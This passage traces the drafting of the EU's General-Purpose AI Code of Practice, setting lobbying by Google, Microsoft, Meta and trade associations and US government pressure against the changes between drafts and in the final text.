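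The AI Office lost a simple way to compare companies. With a common set of figures, it could have quickly seen whether one provider repeated far fewer evaluations than another. However, such figures are easy to manipulate, because a company can raise its percentage by running easier tests.

### Publishing safety documents

The December draft committed signatories to publish, "at a minimum", their Frameworks and their Model Reports or similar documents. The Chairs had already eased this duty after providers complained that it was burdensome and went beyond the Act. Companies could redact commercial details after weighing the harm against the public benefit, and they could publish a model card (a short description of a model and its test results) instead of a full report.

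Under the third draft, signatories would publish documents only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The Chairs said they added this condition to align the commitment better with the Act. Cost cannot have been the main reason, because they acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry.

The companies' scope argument is strong on this point. Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, but neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires them to publish safety reports. The Chairs could derive a duty to publish from Article 55 only where publication helps to assess or reduce a risk. It often does, for example when a hospital needs to know about a model's hacking abilities to protect its network, or when researchers find a mistake in a company's evaluation. But the provider is the first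 to judge whether publication is necessary, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it is not.

The final text kept the condition but reduced what companies have to publish when it is met. Summaries are enough for both Frameworks and Model Reports, and companies need not publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe model. The third draft would also have required companies to publish their reasons for releasing the model, whereas the final text requires only high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the precautions.

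Samwald and colleagues also removed the provision for weighing commercial harm against the benefit to society. Providers may now leave out whatever is necessary "to protect sensitive commercial information". Google had asked in February for protection of trade secrets, and the final text gives companies more such protection in published safety documents than any earlier draft discussed here.

### Model documentation and acceptable-use policies

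The documentation duty applies to a wider group of providers, including those whose models pose no systemic risk. In the third draft's transparency section, Oliver and her vice-chair Rishi Bommasani replaced the second draft's long table with a form, and dropped or shortened many of its entries:

- On energy used in training, the form asks only for the amount and how the provider measured it. The second draft's extra questions, such as where the hardware was, are gone.
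- Providers no longer have to name the firms that manage human data workers, or give the workers' number and location.
- The names of web crawlers, the share of data from each source, and the methods for dealing with copyrighted material are gone from the form.
- Only providers of models with systemic risk have to explain how a model's architecture departs from standard practice.
- Providers can describe either the intended uses or the restricted ones, and no longer have to list the high-risk systems that could include the model.

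Several of these changes match requests from Google and Microsoft. Providers must also report the model's size band on the form, as Google wanted, but they still have to state the total number of parameters, which they may round to two significant figures. The form still includes the figure for computation used in inference, which Microsoft had asked the Chairs to drop.

Most of the cuts brought the documentation closer to the Act, but one may have removed too much. The second draft required every provider covered by the measure to describe all its tests and their results. The form has an entry for evaluation results only in its part on models with systemic risk, although Article 53 requires them for other models too. A provider that filled in only the form could therefore have failed to comply with the Act.

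The cuts also reduced the information authorities could get about training data, although MEPs wanted more. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reports that Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the March letter, expressed "serious concerns" in February about the data's transparency and whether companies building on the models could get the information.

The third draft also requires national authorities to request documents through the AI Office, whereas previously they could request them directly. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks. But providers must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after withdrawing a model, a period the second draft did not specify.

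The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that the third draft dramatically limited transparency by requiring providers to disclose only "contact details". The documentation measure did require them to publish only those details, but the second draft, like the third, had only encouraged providers to publish the documentation. The duty to publish contact details was new, and it helps companies that want to request information.

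An acceptable-use policy explains what a provider's customers may and may not do with its model. The second draft's appendix listed ten elements that such a policy should contain, including security rules, any monitoring of users, and the criteria for closing an account. The third draft let a provider supply a link to its policy or a copy of it, or state that it had none. The Act requires documentation of the "acceptable use policies applicable", which does not clearly oblige a provider to have a policy, let alone one with ten elements. The Commission's page, reproduced by Sidley, confirms that the final Code kept the documentation form.

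### Near misses and serious incidents

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. For example, a model might help an attacker break into a hospital's network, but the staff stop the attack before it harms anyone. Reports of near misses can help a regulator prevent the next attack, but providers may struggle to define and find them.

The second draft encouraged providers to report near misses. The third draft dropped that encouragement and required providers to report near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. That report had to include any known near misses in which "a similar serious incident" had almost occurred beforehand. The provider in the hospital example would have had to report the near miss only if a similar attack later succeeded.

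The final text softened the reporting duty. A serious incident report must describe any patterns from the provider's monitoring that are reasonably connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". Providers must include this information in later reports but can leave it out of the first.

But Samwald and colleagues gave near misses a larger role in a provider's own work, requiring it to consider them when it identifies risks. The provider may also have to reassess its Framework after a near miss, or update the Model Report if the attempted attack seriously undermines its reasons for considering the model safe. The AI Office would then receive the updated report within five business days, so it might learn of the hospital case even though no incident report was required.

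The rules on actual incidents became stricter in March. The second draft had required reports "without undue delay", while the third draft set deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The third draft also required providers to keep their records for 36 months instead of 12, and the final text extended this to at least five years.

The Chairs also removed a passage that had let providers concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure. That passage had left out violations of fundamental rights. The third draft required providers to report such violations within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and the final text kept this deadline. If the recruitment software illegally rejected applicants because of their origin, the model's provider might therefore have to report the case, even if it had already decided that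 discrimination was not a systemic risk.

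## February to April 2025: pressure from the US government

While the Chairs were working on the third draft, Donald Trump's new administration attacked the EU's digital rules in general. It complained about the Code itself only after that draft had appeared, in a letter from the US Mission to the EU. The order matters because some politicians who had negotiated the AI Act suspected that the third draft had been softened to please Washington.

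### Attacks on EU digital law in general

Trump called the EU's technology rules "a form of taxation" in Davos in January 2025, according to *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a Bloomberg article by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli. *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*, from CBS News, reports that Vice President JD Vance said at the summit on 11 February that the administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". He also warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off".

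Vance criticised the Digital Services Act for "policing so-called misinformation". Brussels Signal (2025) reported that he also criticised the General Data Protection Regulation, with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in the audience. At the same summit, Virkkunen promised that the Code would create no extra burden. Meta and Google had attacked the draft about a week earlier, which gave her enough reason to make that promise even without Vance's criticism.

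On 21 February, Trump signed a presidential memorandum titled *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties* (Federal Register, 2025). It made it US policy to respond with tariffs and other measures when a foreign government imposes on American companies a fine, tax or "other burden" that is discriminatory or disproportionate, or that is designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property away from them.

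In the memorandum, Trump told the Trade Representative, who conducts US trade policy, to decide whether to reopen investigations into the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. He also ordered officials to identify other foreign rules that harm American companies and recommend a response. In Section 3(g), he told the Trade Representative to set up a process for businesses to report such rules. The memorandum itself imposed no tariffs.

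The memorandum does not mention the AI Act or the Code, and it does not name the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), names the latter two. It also overstates the instruction on taxes by describing it as a direct order to renew the investigations.

The memorandum's criteria are still broad enough to cover the Code. Officials must consider regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, and policies that could make a company risk its intellectual property. Google and Microsoft were making similar complaints about the second draft that month. But a voluntary code is a weak example of a burden a government "imposes", and the Commission could not fine model providers under the AI Act until August 2026. The digital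 services taxes were a much more immediate target.

The administration turned to the AI Act itself on March 31, when the US Trade Representative's office announced its annual report on foreign trade barriers (USTR, 2025). NetChoice, an American trade group for internet companies, welcomed the report for listing the Act as a new compliance burden (*Trump's USTR Puts America First*). The listing is less of a change than it seems, because the EU had not yet formally adopted the Act when the previous year's report came out.

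### The letter about the Code

In April, the US Mission wrote to the European Commission and several European governments. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) first reported this on 25 April, in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, and said the Mission opposed adopting the Code in its current form. Google and Microsoft had also approached the German government two months earlier.

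The letter was not public, so its content is known only from press reports. The most direct quotations are in Haeck's (2025) POLITICO article, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*. The Mission wrote that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", and that the Code needed improvement "to better enable AI innovation". Haeck dates the letter to late April, after the deadline for comments on the third draft. A person familiar with the letter told Volpicelli and colleagues that it called the Code excessively burdensome, and that the US government had offered EU officials access to its technology experts.

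*How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) gives the most specific account of the requests, based on a detailed commentary from the US side. The US side wanted the Code to be more flexible, less prescriptive and closer to the AI Act, with stronger protection for trade secrets and a clearer relationship to EU copyright law.

Neither Haeck nor Volpicelli and colleagues link these subjects to a particular measure that the Mission wanted the Chairs to delete or rewrite, so it is hard to check the letter against the Act. The quoted complaint, that parts of the Code are not in the Act, has the same weakness as the companies' scope argument.

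### Revision, withdrawal or a pause

Reports disagree about how much the Mission asked for:

| Report | What the US government wanted |
|---|---|
| Bertuzzi and Whitford, 25 April | No adoption of the Code in its current form |
| Volpicelli and colleagues, 26 April | The same, in an article about pressure to "ditch" the Code |
| Bloomberg, 29 April | Implementation of the whole AI Act on hold unless the EU addressed US concerns |
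| Bertuzzi, 29 April | A pause of the AI Act, or at least repairs to the Code |
| Agence Europe | Withdrawal of the Code |

The report that the US government asked for the Code to be withdrawn is the least reliable. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* cites Bloomberg for this claim. Bloomberg wrote of pressure to "ditch" the rulebook in its headline and opening sentence, but described the letter itself as opposing the Code "in its current form". The US government would also have had little reason to list amendments or offer its experts' help if it had wanted the Code withdrawn.

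The request for a pause is better supported. Bertuzzi and a later version of the Bloomberg story, *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), both report it. Bloomberg says the Americans wanted a pause if the EU did not address their concerns, while Bertuzzi says they asked for a pause and named fixes to the Code as the minimum. Bertuzzi also calls the American submission a démarche, a formal diplomatic approach by one government to another, which carries more weight than a reply to a consultation.

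Most likely, the Mission preferred a pause but would have accepted a revised Code. With the AI Office's support, the Chairs could within weeks have made the revisions the letter requested. Neither they nor the Commission alone could pause the Act, because its dates are part of the law and only Parliament and the member states can change them.

### How closely the letter matched the companies' requests

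According to Haeck, the letter echoed many concerns that American technology companies and their lobbyists had already raised. The subjects Bertuzzi lists support this. Besides Google and Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, had criticised the first draft in a December 2024 article by two of its executives (Heiber and Torres, 2024).

| US request | Earlier request or complaint from business |
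|---|---|
| More flexibility | Google wanted the Code to set objectives without prescribing how to reach them |
| Less prescription | Google called the Code "overly prescriptive"; Microsoft said much the same about its security measures |
| Closer alignment with the AI Act | Google, Microsoft and the Chamber all argued that the drafts went beyond the Act |
| Protection of trade secrets | Google, Microsoft and the Chamber all asked for it or warned of disclosure |
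| Clearer relationship with copyright law | Google wanted no effects outside the EU; Microsoft wanted the Code to rely on articles, not recitals |

Copyright is the weakest match, because Google and Microsoft had asked for specific limits, whereas a request to clarify the relationship with EU law could lead to a stricter or a looser text. The five subjects do not include external evaluation, although Google and Microsoft objected to it and Heiber and Torres had complained about testing by "undefined third parties". The Americans may have included it under prescription or alignment. The list also omits the Chamber's complaints that the first draft gave small firms lighter duties and that it departed from the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

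This much overlap is good evidence that the US government adopted the industry's position, but weaker evidence that any company helped to write the letter. By April, the main arguments had been public for months, and an official at the Mission could have quickly collected all five requests from public sources. For example, the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a technology trade association's blog post about the third draft, also called for full alignment with the Act and a proportionate text.

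### The Commission's replies

The Commission made no public concessions. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed to Bloomberg that it had received the letter, and Agence Europe reported that it would not back down. Regnier also told Haeck that companies that signed the Code would benefit from "increased trust" and a "reduced administrative burden", which did not address the complaint that parts of the Code were not in the Act.

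Commissioners had taken a similar position before the letter. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that Virkkunen insisted the EU applied its technology rules fairly to companies from any country, while Competition Commissioner Teresa Ribera said the EU "cannot transact on human rights" to placate the United States. But the Commission also needed large American companies to sign the code. Haeck concluded that it had to find a text that met its own aims but was still acceptable to those companies and the Trump administration. The commissioners' public refusal to back down is therefore weak evidence of which changes to the text the Commission would accept.

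In May, an AI Office official told Euronews that American companies were still "very proactive" and that their attitude had not noticeably changed since the change of administration (Kroet, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also spoken favourably of the Code in late April, saying it "can be helpful". The official's account suggests that the companies had not given up on Brussels and left the matter to Washington. It does not rule out that they also appealed to Washington, because a company can attend the Chairs' workshops and brief American diplomats in the same week.

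MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* reported that a "top AI scientist" advised the drafters to treat the US government's letter as suggestions for improving the Code rather than as an attempt to find fault with it. This advice is sensible for some of the requests, since a measure can be too vague about copyright no matter who points it out. It is harder to follow when the same government also wants to pause the whole law and has threatened tariffs over foreign regulation.

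The letter may also have contributed to the delay of the final text. Caroli and Uuk (2025) attributed the delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. The official who spoke to Kroet said instead that the Commission had received requests to extend the consultations. Both explanations could be true, depending on who made the requests. But a letter from late April can hardly be the main reason the Chairs missed a deadline on 2 May, because a text that was nearly ready would have needed only a few more days.

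### What the dates rule out

The US Mission's letter commenting on the third draft came after that draft was published on 11 March. The letter could therefore have influenced the changes between the third draft and the final text in July, but not those between the second and third drafts.

The general pressure came just early enough to affect the third draft. Written comments on the second draft closed on 15 January, five days before Trump took office. Vance spoke four weeks before the third draft appeared, and Trump signed the memorandum 18 days before. If the Chairs had kept to their schedule and published the draft in the week of 17 February, the memorandum would probably have come too late to affect it.

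The Chairs' delay could have been a sign of pressure. But according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, blamed a delay to the draft on technology companies, not the US government.

Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the negotiators' letter about the third draft, told Fortune in late March that the political climate might have something to do with the weaker text. He thought the United States was applying pressure, but that it would be "very naive" to try to satisfy the Trump administration, because "it would never be enough". He was speaking a month before the US Mission's letter was first reported, so he must have been referring to the general pressure or to contacts that had not become public. He did not describe any such contacts.

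The list of systemic risks is where Vance's speech would most likely have influenced the third draft, since he attacked rules about misinformation. In March, the Chairs removed the reference to election interference and the mandatory item on discrimination, but they had started in this direction before the speech. Fortune points out that the first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, while the second, published a month before Trump took office, no longer mentioned it specifically.

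Other changes in March went against what Vance wanted. The Chairs required external assessment of more risks and introduced fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They would hardly have done so if their main aim had been to give the Code Vance's "deregulatory flavor". The dates alone do not rule out that the Commission or the Chairs made concessions on a few politically sensitive items, but neither the speech nor the memorandum contained a request about the Code that could be compared with the third draft.

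### Whether companies asked Washington to act

The clearest request for the US government's help came from the US Chamber of Commerce. In a Chamber article published on 11 December 2024, Heiber and Torres called the first draft "deeply flawed" and wrote that they "urge U.S. policymakers to engage with European counterparts" about it. Joe Biden was still president, so American business sought the government's help before the new administration took office. But the Chamber represents companies across the economy, and the article does not show which members wanted the request.

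At the February event where he rejected the draft, Joel Kaplan of Meta said that the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies. Volpicelli and colleagues reported that he added, "obviously we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience". This shows that Meta intended to complain to Washington about its treatment in Europe, but not what it later told the administration about the Code.

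Two submissions from March asked the US government to act against foreign rules more generally. On 11 March, the day the third draft was published, CCIA (2025), a trade association for large technology companies, announced that it had asked the Trade Representative to make digital trade barriers a focus of negotiations. CCIA's own research centre estimated that complying with the EU's digital rules costs each of the five largest American technology companies an average of $430 million a year. The announcement did not mention the Code.

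Two days later, Google (2025) sent the White House a submission in response to the government's public call for comments on its planned AI strategy. Google asked officials to engage foreign governments "to deter efforts to impose measures that restrict AI development". It also objected to broad disclosure requirements "as contemplated in the EU". These probably included the requirements in the Code, although Google did not name the Code.

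Part of the submission resembles Google's objection to third-party testing under the Code. Google proposed that developers have their most capable models tested in cooperation with their own governments, and that other countries accept the results. It wanted to "test once, run everywhere" and avoid duplicate testing before a model could enter a market. The proposal would have given American companies a strong argument against tests by the AI Office. It would not have replaced the Code's external evaluators, because the provider chooses them and does not need their approval.

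These sources establish that American business wanted the US government to oppose EU digital rules, and that at least the Chamber wanted it to take up the Code. None of them shows that a company asked for the April letter, supplied its text or chose its five subjects. The best evidence of this would be correspondence between the companies and the US Mission, or complaints about the Code submitted through the reporting process that Trump ordered in February.

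## April to July 2025: the last round and the published Code

Companies and trade associations preferred the third draft to the second but still wanted substantial changes. Several of their papers name the measures they objected to, so readers can check the requested changes against the final text.

### What the associations asked for

At the start of April, a group of national digital associations published an open letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025). They called the draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction" and asked the Commission and the member states for a simpler text and for more legal certainty for companies that fine-tune other firms' models. They did not name any measure that the Chairs should delete or rewrite. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports twelve signatories, but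 a copy of the letter on the Czech Confederation of Industry's website lists fifteen, so some may have joined later.

Eight associations from Central and Eastern Europe, three of which had signed the letter, were much more specific. In a paper attached to it, Bachvarov, Vinnai, Černiauskas and colleagues (2025) listed eleven areas of concern. They wanted the Chairs to remove external assessment and the measure on memorisation. They also wanted developers to obey signals other than robots.txt only if the developers had agreed to them. As for the list of systemic risks, they argued that nobody could assess manipulation at the level of the model and that loss of control was "generally considered a theoretical risk".

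The German internet industry association eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, had published its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) two days before the deadline for comments. eco praised the new documentation form and the narrower list of risks. But it objected to external assessment, which it thought would endanger trade secrets, and called the definition of harmful manipulation too broad. It also argued that the AI Act was a democratically agreed balance of interests, so any additions should go through the legislature. The politicians who negotiated the Act had used a similar argument in March to oppose removing risks from the list.

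One of eco's smaller complaints led to a change in the final Code. The third draft required providers to keep model documentation until ten years after they withdrew a model, which eco considered excessive. In the final Transparency chapter, the ten years run from the model's release (Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025, an unofficial online edition by one of the Vice-Chairs). For a model withdrawn four years after release, this shortens the period from fourteen years to ten.

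The associations did worse on copyright. The Chairs tightened the measure on memorisation and gave rightsholders a say in which new opt-out signals count as generally agreed. But they deleted the measure on purchased datasets, which Bachvarov and colleagues had mainly wanted to limit.

### Microsoft's requests and the final text

The most detailed paper is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (number SG2504080025 in the German parliament's lobby register). Microsoft's German subsidiary filed it, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), and sent the five pages to the economics ministry on 8 April, nine days after the deadline for written comments. Microsoft sent the ministry two more papers on the AI Act in June, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), while the Chairs were finishing the Code.

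Microsoft's register entry also lists it as a member of eco and of Bitkom, one of the associations behind the open letter. The company says in the entry that it helps its associations prepare position papers. The similar complaints are therefore not independent evidence that the draft had gone too far, though the entry does not show that Microsoft wrote either document.

The table compares Microsoft's main requests on models with systemic risk with the final safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues:

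| Microsoft's request | Result | Decisive words or change in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the adequacy assessment for each model | Granted | Providers assess whether "the processes and measures in the Framework are appropriate" |
| Drop fixed qualifications for evaluation teams | Mostly granted | "Indicative qualifications" |
| Test only in languages the provider claims to support | Granted | No rule on languages |
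| Merge overlapping Commitments | Partly granted | Ten Commitments instead of sixteen |
| Leave the choice of monitoring methods to providers | Partly granted | "examples of post-market monitoring methods", but providers must monitor their own products |
| Report only confirmed serious incidents | Partly granted | Incident reports cover related patterns, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses" |
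| Take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list | Refused | Still among the risks "treated as specified systemic risks" |
| Keep finished products out of the assessment | Mostly refused | Evaluations must "match the expected use context" |
| Make external assessment optional | Mostly refused | "Signatories will ensure" it, with two exceptions |

Microsoft's lobbying was most successful on how providers organise their work, and least successful on which risks they must assess and whether outsiders must test for those risks.

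### Adequacy assessments for each model

The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, or when the provider knows that it will. Under Measure II.9.2 of the third draft, the provider would then have had four weeks to send the AI Office forecasts of the model's capabilities, its potential risks, and plans for assessing and reducing them. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft objected that most providers would still be training the model at that point, so the assessment would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading". It proposed moving the useful parts into the provider's Framework and Model Report.

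Samwald and colleagues largely did this. They kept an early deadline only for the Framework, which a provider must confirm "no later than four weeks after having notified the Commission". The Framework must include estimates of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached.

Microsoft was right that a forecast made halfway through training would often be wrong, but a rough plan for a particular model could help the AI Office ask in time about dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model's weights. Under the final text, the Office learns about the provider's general plans at this stage but normally gets no full report on the model until it goes on the market. The provider must still run lighter tests during development, at points it chooses and justifies in the Framework.

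### Evaluators and languages

Microsoft and eco both cited the PhD as an example of excessive qualifications for evaluators, and eco feared that it would exclude small companies. The complaint was somewhat exaggerated, because the third draft also accepted other evidence of expertise. Microsoft argued more convincingly that in large companies, researchers may design a test and security engineers run it. The final text accommodates such teams by requiring them to "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge" and treating the specific qualifications as indications of expertise.

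Microsoft said that providers lacked the data and tools to test for systemic risks in every major European language, and wanted to limit the tests to languages that a provider claims to support. The final text does not require testing even in those languages.

The shortage of tools is a difficulty, but a language can still matter for safety even if the provider doesn't advertise support for it. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in English but helps in Lithuanian, an attacker can use a translation program. Samwald and colleagues require safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). A provider that knew about the gap in Lithuanian could hardly claim to meet that standard, but no specific rule requires it to look for the gap.

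### Monitoring and overlapping Commitments

Microsoft objected that Measure II.4.14 of the third draft required providers to monitor finished products, either to detect forbidden uses or as part of the products they ran themselves. The final text lists eleven examples of monitoring methods, including collecting information about forbidden uses, user feedback and rewards for finding faults. Providers must take the examples into account but can choose among them.

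Providers must still monitor their own products. This limit is sensible because a company can study its own chatbot without inspecting its customers' products. Providers with the most popular chatbots have the most to learn from this monitoring.

The third draft had sixteen Commitments on safety and security, according to LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text has ten, but it keeps some of the duties from the Commitments that were removed. External evaluation, for example, no longer has its own Commitment but is covered in an appendix that the evaluation measure makes binding. Microsoft had also suggested merging the Commitments on risk analysis and on safety and security mitigations, but the final text keeps them separate.

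### Manipulation and finished products

Microsoft wanted to move harmful manipulation to the optional part of the risk list. Its best argument relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. People have long manipulated each other without AI, and weaker models can write propaganda too. But a more capable model can hold a long conversation and adapt its arguments to one person, so this risk probably grows with capability. A provider can measure part of it, for instance by testing whether volunteers change their minds after talking to the model.

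Microsoft also argued that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits manipulative AI systems. That is a weak reason to skip the assessment, because people running illegal influence campaigns will not obey the prohibition, and a provider cannot learn from it how useful its model would be to them.

Samwald and colleagues kept manipulation and loss of control on the mandatory list. They made the description of manipulation more precise, so that it now covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This partly addresses eco's complaint that the definition was too broad, although the mention of beliefs could also widen it. They also replied directly to the argument that a risk should come off the list because the evidence is incomplete, by including a precautionary principle for risks where the data "does not yet permit a complete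 assessment".

In its request about finished products, Microsoft asked the Chairs to remove Measure II.11.1, apparently by mistake. That measure dealt with external assessment, which Microsoft wanted to make optional elsewhere in the same paper. It was clear enough that Microsoft wanted providers to assess the model and treat its use in products only as optional context. Under the final text, the chapter does not regulate AI systems, but tests must still reflect the tools and software that people will probably combine with the model.

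### The closed last stage

The public never got a fourth draft to comment on, although 102 days passed between the deadline for comments on the third draft and the publication of the final text. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported at the end of April that the Commission would not say whether it would meet the legal deadline of 2 May. The Commission had already said, in a consultation on related guidelines, that it expected the Code in May or June.

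Companies also met Virkkunen's cabinet, her personal staff, and asked for a Code that was "as simple as possible". Simplifying it could mean merging Commitments that repeat each other, with little loss to the public, or dropping duties altogether.

Civil society groups learned about one late change from a Commission presentation. The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* said the presentation implied "the deletion of public transparency". A coalition of organisations and academics then protested in a public statement, which MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) summarised on 7 July, three days before the Code was published. The coalition argued that the Act supported making providers' risk-management documents public.

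The final text keeps some public transparency, since providers must still publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Without the earlier version, outsiders cannot tell whether the protesters overstated the cut or the Chairs restored part of the duty in the last few days.

Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a group of MEPs alleged the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing and reducing risks. The group included Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, who had also signed the negotiators' letter in March. The MEPs also asked how the Commission could justify not consulting Parliament when "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

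The word "reportedly" means that the MEPs were passing on what they had heard. The Commission's earlier denial does not settle the matter either. In April, its spokesman Thomas Regnier had told Kroet that all participants "had the same opportunity to engage in the process", but he was replying to a report about the earlier rounds. In that report, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl wrote that civil society groups' participation in workshops was mostly limited to voting for questions with emojis.

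If providers did see the text early, the Commission may have shown it to them because it needed them to sign and they could point out measures that would not work. But this would not explain why Parliament and civil society could not see it too. Early access would have let providers ask for further changes before publication, while everyone else could only protest afterwards.

### The call for a two-year delay

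Shortly before the Code was published, chief executives of European companies called for a two-year delay to the AI Act, saying they needed more time to comply. The Commission refused to move the legal deadlines. But the European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission was willing to discuss when the Code would take effect and suggested the end of 2025 (EPRS, 2025).

That offer had limited value, because the duties in Articles 53 and 55 would begin on 2 August whether or not a company had finished carrying out the Code. It was mainly a sign that the AI Office would be patient with signatories.

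Companies could fairly complain that the Code was some weeks late, but that delay hardly justified postponing the law by two years. The executives' request makes more sense as an objection to the Act itself, which the Chairs could not have resolved by making the Code shorter or less strict.

### Reactions to the final text

CCIA Europe, the European branch of the technology trade association CCIA, was still dissatisfied. Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, said in CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), published the same day as the Code, that the text "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Andrews reports that de Champris also called the Code too prescriptive and broader than the Act. He acknowledged that the Chairs had streamlined the safety measures but thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse.

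From the developers' point of view, de Champris was right about the direction of the copyright changes. The complaints procedure is his better example of a measure that goes beyond the Act, because Article 53 covers opt-outs but not complaints.

His claim about the burden is harder to assess. The Chairs and Vice-Chairs responsible for the safety chapter wrote in a closing statement that they had drafted it for only about 5 to 15 providers of highly advanced models. Most European companies that build on such models would therefore have no duties under it. But the drafters also warned that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and they asked the Commission to update it. Without an update, the chapter could apply to much smaller companies than the drafters intended.

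Civil society groups had mixed feelings about the result. In WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Bruna Martins dos Santos, a policy manager at the human rights organisation, called the final version "more balanced" than the drafts but thought it still put the private sector's interests first.

Benifei also accepted the result, although he had signed the MEPs' complaint. On 16 July, he and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). Benifei had told Andrews that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He added that providers had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code".

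### Who signed

On 17 July, the AI Office invited providers to sign the Code and promised to publish the signatories' names on 1 August (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI had already said that it would sign, and Google said the same on 30 July.

The Commission has since updated the list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. As of September 2026, the list included 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not listed.

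Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter is by far the longest of the three, so xAI's choice more likely reflected an objection to the copyright measures than a wish to avoid work. The Chairs had made several of those measures stricter in July.

### Meta's refusal

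Joel Kaplan announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign the Code. In the statement quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", though the quoted passages do not specify which measures. He also said Meta shared the concerns of the European companies that had asked for more time.

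Kaplan had made the same complaint about scope in February. Since then, the Chairs had softened the text by removing all the performance indicators, deleting the measure on purchased datasets and reducing what companies have to publish about safety, but Meta still declined to sign.

The concessions may still have been useful. Microsoft and Google may have signed because of them, or they may have been willing to sign the third draft as it was. Neither company had to decide whether to sign that draft, so their signatures cannot settle the question. Both also had reasons to sign that had nothing to do with the wording, such as the easier treatment the Commission had promised signatories.

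The signatures provide some evidence of how much the companies cared about the requests the Chairs refused. Microsoft signed a Code that kept manipulation on the mandatory list and external evaluation as the default. Google signed despite its objections to the copyright chapter. Whatever the companies had said during the drafting, these points were not serious enough to keep them from signing. The Chairs could probably have refused a few more requests without losing either signature, though it is impossible to say how many.

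## How far the changes can be traced to lobbying

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that big technology companies had "successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code than could have been". They argued that the companies had better access to the Chairs than anyone else, and that the third draft contained changes the companies had requested. The evidence on access is good, but linking a particular change to a particular request is harder because the Chairs were also dealing with legal advice and hundreds of other submissions.

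### The watchdogs' method

The two groups interviewed participants, read confidential papers in which Google, Microsoft and Meta criticised the drafts, and compared the second draft with the third. Most of the participants they quoted by name worked for organisations that wanted a stricter Code, such as the human rights group Article 19. The European Writers' Council confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that two of its officers had spoken to the groups, and it called the Code's drafting process flawed. No company gave its own account of the workshops, and the European Commission did not answer the groups' questions before publication.

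Such witnesses are fairly reliable on simple facts, such as whether they could speak in a meeting, but less so on why the Chairs rewrote a measure, since they were not present when the Chairs made the change.

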